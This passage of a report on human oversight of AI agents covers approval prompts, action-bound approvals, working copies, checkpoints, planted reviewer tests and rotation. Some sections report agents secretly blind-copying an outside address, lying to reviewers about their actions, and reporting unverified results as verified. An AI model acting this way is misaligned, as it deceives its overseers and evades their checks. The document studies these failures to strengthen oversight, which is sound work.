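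Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

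Singapore's guidance is more specific about agents but isn't binding. The government launched it in January 2026, and the current version is from May, with an update in June. IMDA advises organizations to require human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior, and anything else the user chooses. It recommends enforcing approval through the system rather than through instructions, which the agent may "forget". If the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, the action should not go ahead. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, so an organization that followed the advice literally could overwhelm its staff with prompts about routine emails. IMDA warns about alert fatigue but doesn't explain how to weigh it against the value of another prompt.

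IMDA also recommends checking whether approvals still work by tracking how often people refuse or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. However, a refusal rate alone can be misleading, since Ana and Ben in the opening example refused equally often but differed greatly in skill. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring what people detect and how well they intervene. A company could do this by planting harmless copies of bad actions among the prompts, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its own reviewers stop.

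## Interfaces that support live and later review

Reviewers miss an agent's bad actions partly because prompts show commands instead of their consequences, and because records make it hard to find the step that went wrong. Designers have proposed remedies for both problems, but researchers have tested few of them with people, and most of those tests used tasks other than approving an agent's actions.

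### Showing effects instead of commands

A person who approves `python3 setup.py` allows everything the script does, but the approval prompt doesn't show what the script contains. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, lost or leaked files, or had a flaw that would let them do so. Problems with human review were among the causes in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action (some reports fell into both groups). People mostly report disasters, so these counts don't show how common uninformative prompts are. Zhong and colleagues also argue that uninformative prompts drive users to turn prompts off. If so, such prompts may have contributed to more than 31 reports.

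Yan built software that tries to predict the effects of an agent's actions. An AI model reads the name, description and expected inputs of each of the agent's tools and labels the tool's consequences, such as deleting something or spending money. On 100 tools it had not seen, the model agreed with human annotators about the main kind of action for 90% and about the full set of action labels for 69%. Many of these tools were deliberately ambiguous, so everyday ones may be easier to label. But the labels describe what a tool can do in general, so a tool that sends messages gets the same label whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger.

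Observing a command's effect is more reliable, but the command has to run somewhere harmless first. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts the changes. It can therefore list exactly which files a command created, changed or deleted.

### One script, before and after redesign

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a real permission prompt from Codex. The user had asked Codex to replace "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex asked to run a script that would check whether the file existed, prepare an error message, make the change and search the file for both words.

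| | Original prompt | Redesigned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the person reads | The whole script | The file's name, with "hello" changed to "replaced" |
| What they have to work out | What each command does | Whether they wanted this change |
| What "don't ask again" covers | Later uses of `sed -i`, which can edit any file | Later access to this file |

To produce the redesigned prompt, the software runs the script on a working copy. If the script tries to read a password or login key, the software pauses it and immediately asks the person for permission, because nobody can undo a disclosure. The software then lists the changes using its own records, not the agent's description, and the person compares them with the request. If they approve, the software applies the recorded changes. It shouldn't run the script again, because a script that downloads code, for example, might do something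 different the second time.

That last step matters because an approval protects people only if the approved action is the one that happens. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight agent systems where this could be measured. In the paper's design, the software writes the proposed action in a standard form, uses that to build the approval prompt and compute a digital fingerprint, and then executes only the stored action with that fingerprint. Similarly, under European payment rules, a customer's payment code is valid only for the amount and payee they saw.

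Kodathala and colleagues tested their prompts on 15 AI models acting as reviewers. In one case, the user wanted to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added an outside address as a blind copy. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the agent's description, which didn't mention the copy, but refused it when they saw a prompt built from the action itself. Across 23 harmful requests, these prompts raised the catch rate from 30% to 98%. The false alarm rate also rose from zero to 16%, mostly because the test materials contained placeholder text that the models treated as suspicious. Without those refusals, it would have been 2%.

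The models did better because the agent's descriptions often left out the evidence they needed. A person reading their hundredth prompt might overlook that evidence even when the prompt includes it. Neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues tested their designs with people. The closest human evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers refused more unsafe actions when the prompt added exact details, the user's restriction and a log. Another 20 volunteers saw the same facts linked by their combined consequences, which is the right comparison for separating the effect of how the facts are arranged from the effect of adding them. But groups of 20 can reliably reveal only large differences, of about 22 percentage points if individual catch rates have a standard deviation of 25 points.

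A list of effects can also be too long to read. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, work on the Linux kernel left more than 100,000 changed files to accept. A person could review that many only if the software grouped routine output and started the list with deletions and changes made outside the project.

Some of a command's effects appear only after it has finished running. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system in which a command runs first and an AI model then allows or blocks it based on a report of its effects. The model is instructed to look for behavior that will start at a later build or startup, and not to treat the absence of observed network activity as proof of safety. A person reading the same report would need the same instructions.

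### Warnings that change their appearance

Clearer content doesn't help someone who has stopped looking at warnings. Varying a warning's appearance addresses this habituation, and it helped students keep rejecting risky apps in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues. Designers could vary a permission prompt's color or layout, but they should keep the buttons in place because moving them could cause accidental approvals.

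Changing how warnings look has limited benefits. Students who saw changing warnings still became less careful, and a new color doesn't help someone who can't read shell commands. The novelty may also wear off over months of daily use. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk notices for chatbot users, recommends longer trials for this reason. It also recommends limiting redundant notices.

A different design highlights only the prompts that software rates as risky, so a prompt's appearance indicates its estimated risk. This can help people find the important prompts, but they may also learn to ignore the rest, including prompts for dangerous actions that the software failed to flag.

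### Making a judgment before seeing the agent's reasons

People tend to accept an answer that an AI has already given. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before accepting it, such as giving their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared these steps with showing people only an AI's recommendation and an explanation. The steps made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but people liked the most effective designs least. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can make people perform worse.

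Later results are mixed. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps failed particularly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

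An agent's explanation can draw attention away from the action. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who believes the agent's explanation whenever it is visible. In tests where the agent lied about its action, 54% of attacks succeeded against this reviewer when the explanation was shown and 5% when it was hidden. This gap follows largely from how they defined the reviewer. For the real AI models, removing the explanation changed almost nothing. Still, hiding the explanation until the person has answered has little downside and would protect anyone who behaves like the simulated reviewer.

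Software could ask a person what they expect a command to do before showing them its effects. For a cleanup script, it could ask which folder should change. If the person answers "reports" and the script has deleted something in "invoices", the software can point out the mismatch. This relies less on the person's attention because the software makes the comparison.

The extra question takes time. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment, people under time pressure who answered first took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. At that rate, asking the question at 100 prompts a day would add about 23 minutes, and asking it at five would add just over one minute. The question therefore suits a few serious actions better than every prompt.

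### Ways to postpone the decision

A person can avoid a rushed live decision if the software keeps an agent's action from taking full effect. It can write changes to a working copy, hold outgoing messages in a queue, or delay an action briefly so that someone can cancel it. It can also save checkpoints, earlier states that a person or agent can restore.

Briefly delaying an agent's emails helps only if someone notices a mistake before the email is sent. Suppose a person catches 60% of mistaken emails, after ten minutes on average, and the chance of noticing stays constant from minute to minute. A 30-second delay then stops only about 3% of the mistaken emails (60% × (1 − e^(−0.5/10)) ≈ 2.9%), while a 30-minute delay stops 57%.

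A short delay before an agent's changes become permanent should work better when the harm is conspicuous. Among Zhong and colleagues' reports that gave the information, users noticed the harm immediately in 83%, yet 40% of cases involved losses that nobody could fully recover. With such a delay, many of these users might have saved their files. But the 83% is probably too high for agents' mistakes in general, since people can't report harm they never notice.

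Zhong and colleagues tested working copies and checkpoints on 11 small projects in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage. YoloFS showed Claude Code a list of changed files after each command. Claude Code noticed the damage and restored an earlier state in eight projects, but accepted the damage as normal in the other three. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source code but treated this as part of deployment. YoloFS still held those changes back, so a person could have rejected them.

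The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a separate test of 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. A program simulated the user and allowed everything, so this test did not measure whether people would make better decisions with YoloFS.

Users want features that help them oversee agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and more than half of the responses called for agents with limits, visible actions or reversible effects. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that permission prompts show more clearly whether an action can be undone, which would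 help people decide which actions can wait for later review.

### One task with a working copy, a queue and checkpoints

Suppose a wholesaler asks an agent to raise its prices by 3%, tell 40 customers and book a courier to deliver samples.

| What the agent does | What the software does | How a person can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Changes 300 prices | Writes them to a working copy and saves a checkpoint after each command | Restore a checkpoint |
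| Writes 40 emails | Holds them in a queue until 4 p.m. | Edit or delete the drafts |
| Books the courier on another company's website | Sends the booking immediately | Cancel it, perhaps for a fee |
| Reports that it has finished | Shows the new prices and the emails together | Accept or reject them |

At 4 p.m. an employee notices that the prices have risen by 30%. They delete the drafts and restore the checkpoint from before the first change. No customer has seen a wrong price, and the employee had time to compare the emails with the price list.

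However, the courier booking still exists. The restored agent has no memory of it, so it books a second courier when it repeats the task. Ordinary software often prevents duplicates by attaching the same identifier to a repeated request. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent writes a new request each time, so an identifier derived from the first request may not match one derived from the second. They cite earlier work in which restored agents could repeat payments.

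The software could prevent this by keeping a list that a restore doesn't erase of completed outside actions, and checking it before sending anything. It could instead ask for live approval or queue the booking too, but queuing won't work if the agent needs the courier's reply before it can continue.

Restoring the checkpoint also doesn't correct the misunderstanding, so if the agent misread "3%" because of a badly formatted instruction, it may misread it again. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

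The original errors also came early, typically 18% of the way through a run, or around step 9 of a 50-step task. The latest checkpoint will therefore often contain the error too. An AI model made these judgments from written records, and nobody reran the tasks to confirm them.

Working copies can also overwrite other people's changes when several people use the same data. If a colleague corrects a price at noon and the agent's copy replaces the whole list at 4 p.m., the correction disappears. The software should check for such conflicts before it applies the agent's changes.

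### Helping later reviewers find the fault

Moving a decision later has little value if the reviewer can't find the mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues redesigned the record to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This is a reasonable way to organize the review, although their test was too small to show that it makes people more accurate. In the wholesaler's case, such a record would show "raise prices by 3%" next to an old and a new price.

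The record should also highlight anything that contradicts the agent's conclusion. Wang and colleagues found such evidence in 68 of the 95 failed runs, and in 60 of those no agent acted on it. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. A reviewer who saw the two statements together would probably notice the problem. But the study included only failed runs. Successful runs may also contain apparent contradictions, so a tool that flagged them all could produce many false alarms.

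Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study usually recognized a defect once they had evidence that exposed it, but the most useful evidence may not be in the record yet. Software could therefore suggest a test for each requirement. For the price list, it could calculate the percentage change for every product and show the largest and smallest, which would expose the mistake without anyone reading 300 prices.

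An auditor who can't check every action should check more of the risky ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are bad, the auditor has time to check 50, and 6 of the bad ones are among the 100 actions with the highest risk scores.

| How the auditor spends 50 checks | Bad actions in the sample, on average |
|---|---|
| All 50 at random | 0.5 |
| 40 from the top 100, 10 from the rest | 2.4 |
| All 50 from the top 100 | 3.0 |

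The last option finds the most bad actions, but it never checks the other 900, so it can't show that the score is wrong about them. The middle option finds 0.6 fewer bad actions on average because it uses ten checks on those 900. Ten checks are too few to learn much from one batch, but over 100 batches the auditor would examine 1,000 supposedly safe actions and would expect to find four or five bad ones.

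*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for such scores, with 12 classes of action that range from reading data to creating other agents. It treats the sensitivity of the data as a separate factor, so reading a customer's medical records can still count as risky. When the auditor investigates a failure, hiding the outcome until they have made a first judgment also protects against hindsight bias.

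### Planted tests

Reviewers have to keep paying attention even when the prompts and records are good. Approval rates can't show whether they are paying attention, but planted tests can. Airports use a method called threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the picture of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they found it. Anthropic's study of paid testers used a similar method. Hsu and colleagues propose regularly testing in this way the people who review agents in finance. Software would insert a wrong but harmless proposal, intercept it if the reviewer approved it, and record the catch rate.

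Planted tests can also change how people judge, by making bad cases less rare. When targets are rare, people become reluctant to report them. In 2007, Wolfe and others found in a laboratory search task that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good cut-off for reporting a target when they went back to searching for rare ones without feedback.

The same shift can go too far. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d') of 1.8, about the same as that of Yan's participants, and approving a bad action does 20 times as much harm as rejecting an acceptable one. One real prompt in 100 is for a bad action. The company adds two planted tests for every 100 real prompts, and the reviewer treats them like real cases when choosing a cut-off.

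| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 50% | 73% |
| False alarm rate | 4% | 12% |

For every 100 real prompts, the reviewer now stops 0.23 more bad actions and about eight more acceptable ones. That is 36 extra false alarms for each extra catch, so the tests do more harm than good if a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The tests would still help a reviewer who had been approving too readily, as Anthropic's testers probably were. A company should therefore measure both false alarms and catches before deciding how often to test reviewers.

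Estimating one person's catch rate also takes many tests, about 92 for a rate of about 60% to be measured to within ten percentage points. A developer who answers 40 prompts a day, one in 50 of them a planted test, would need 115 working days to see that many. Results for a whole team arrive sooner and are less likely to lead to unfair conclusions about one person.

The effect on trust is harder to estimate. Mitchell and colleagues, who also propose planted errors, warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data for performance evaluations. In the example above, two thirds of the bad actions a reviewer sees are tests, so the reviewer may start to treat a real emergency as another drill. Telling staff about the program in advance and revealing each test as soon as the reviewer answers should reduce both problems. Mitchell and colleagues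 suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or more training.

### Rotation and long runs of approvals

Rotation addresses tiredness and the decline in attention during long watches. In Mackworth's test, regular rest largely prevented that decline. Under European aviation rules, airport screeners also rotate. They normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes on something else.

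Rotating the people who oversee agents takes extra time, because each new reviewer has to learn what the agent has been doing. If a handover takes five minutes and happens every half hour, handovers use a sixth of the reviewers' time. Rotation also can't make people judge better than they do when fresh, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Rotation makes the most sense for continuous live monitoring, where a lapse of a few minutes can have serious consequences.

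A long run of approvals is weak evidence that a reviewer needs a break. If 1% of actions are bad, a perfect reviewer will approve 100 in a row about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Hsu and colleagues suggest also looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Reviewers can easily fake these signs if managers reward them, for example by waiting ten seconds before clicking without reading anything.

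Software can't yet detect habituation well from what reviewers write. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether five consecutive comments came from the later half of a reviewer's history. The best version recognized 88% of the groups of later comments but wrongly flagged about 62% of the earlier ones. Even a perfect version would detect only that a reviewer had become more experienced, and experienced reviewers aren't necessarily careless.

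A long run of approvals is more useful as a trigger for a planted test, which measures attention directly. The software should not stop asking because of it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If the records show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest. The company would then have to rely on other controls instead of counting those approvals as oversight.

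### Matching designs to decisions

| Design | Decision it supports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that show effects | Live approval | Moderate: large gains for AI reviewers, and one small human test of more detailed prompts |
| Approval tied to the exact action | Live approval | Strong for preventing later changes to the action; doesn't improve judgment |
| Warnings that vary in appearance | Live approval | Moderate: a three-week human experiment with phone apps |
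| Judgment before the agent's reasons | Live approval and staged review | Mixed: human experiments with AI advice |
| Working copies | Staged review | Moderate in software tests; no measure of human judgment |
| Queues | Staged review | Reasoning from timing |
| Brief delays | Live monitoring | Reasoning from timing; weak if nobody is watching |
| Checkpoints | Live monitoring and audit | Moderate for files; weak for outside services and faulty plans |
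| Records of requirements and assumptions | Staged review and audit | Weak: a human test with 12 people |
| Contradictions and suggested tests | Staged review and audit | Weak: inferred from failed runs and coding tasks |
| Sampling by risk | Audit | Arithmetic; depends on the quality of the risk score |
| Planted tests | Live approval and staged review | Strong as a measurement; moderate for changing behavior, from visual search |
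| Rotation and breaks | Live monitoring | Moderate: human experiments on long watches |
| Checks on long runs of approvals | Live approval and staged review | Weak alone; useful for timing a planted test |
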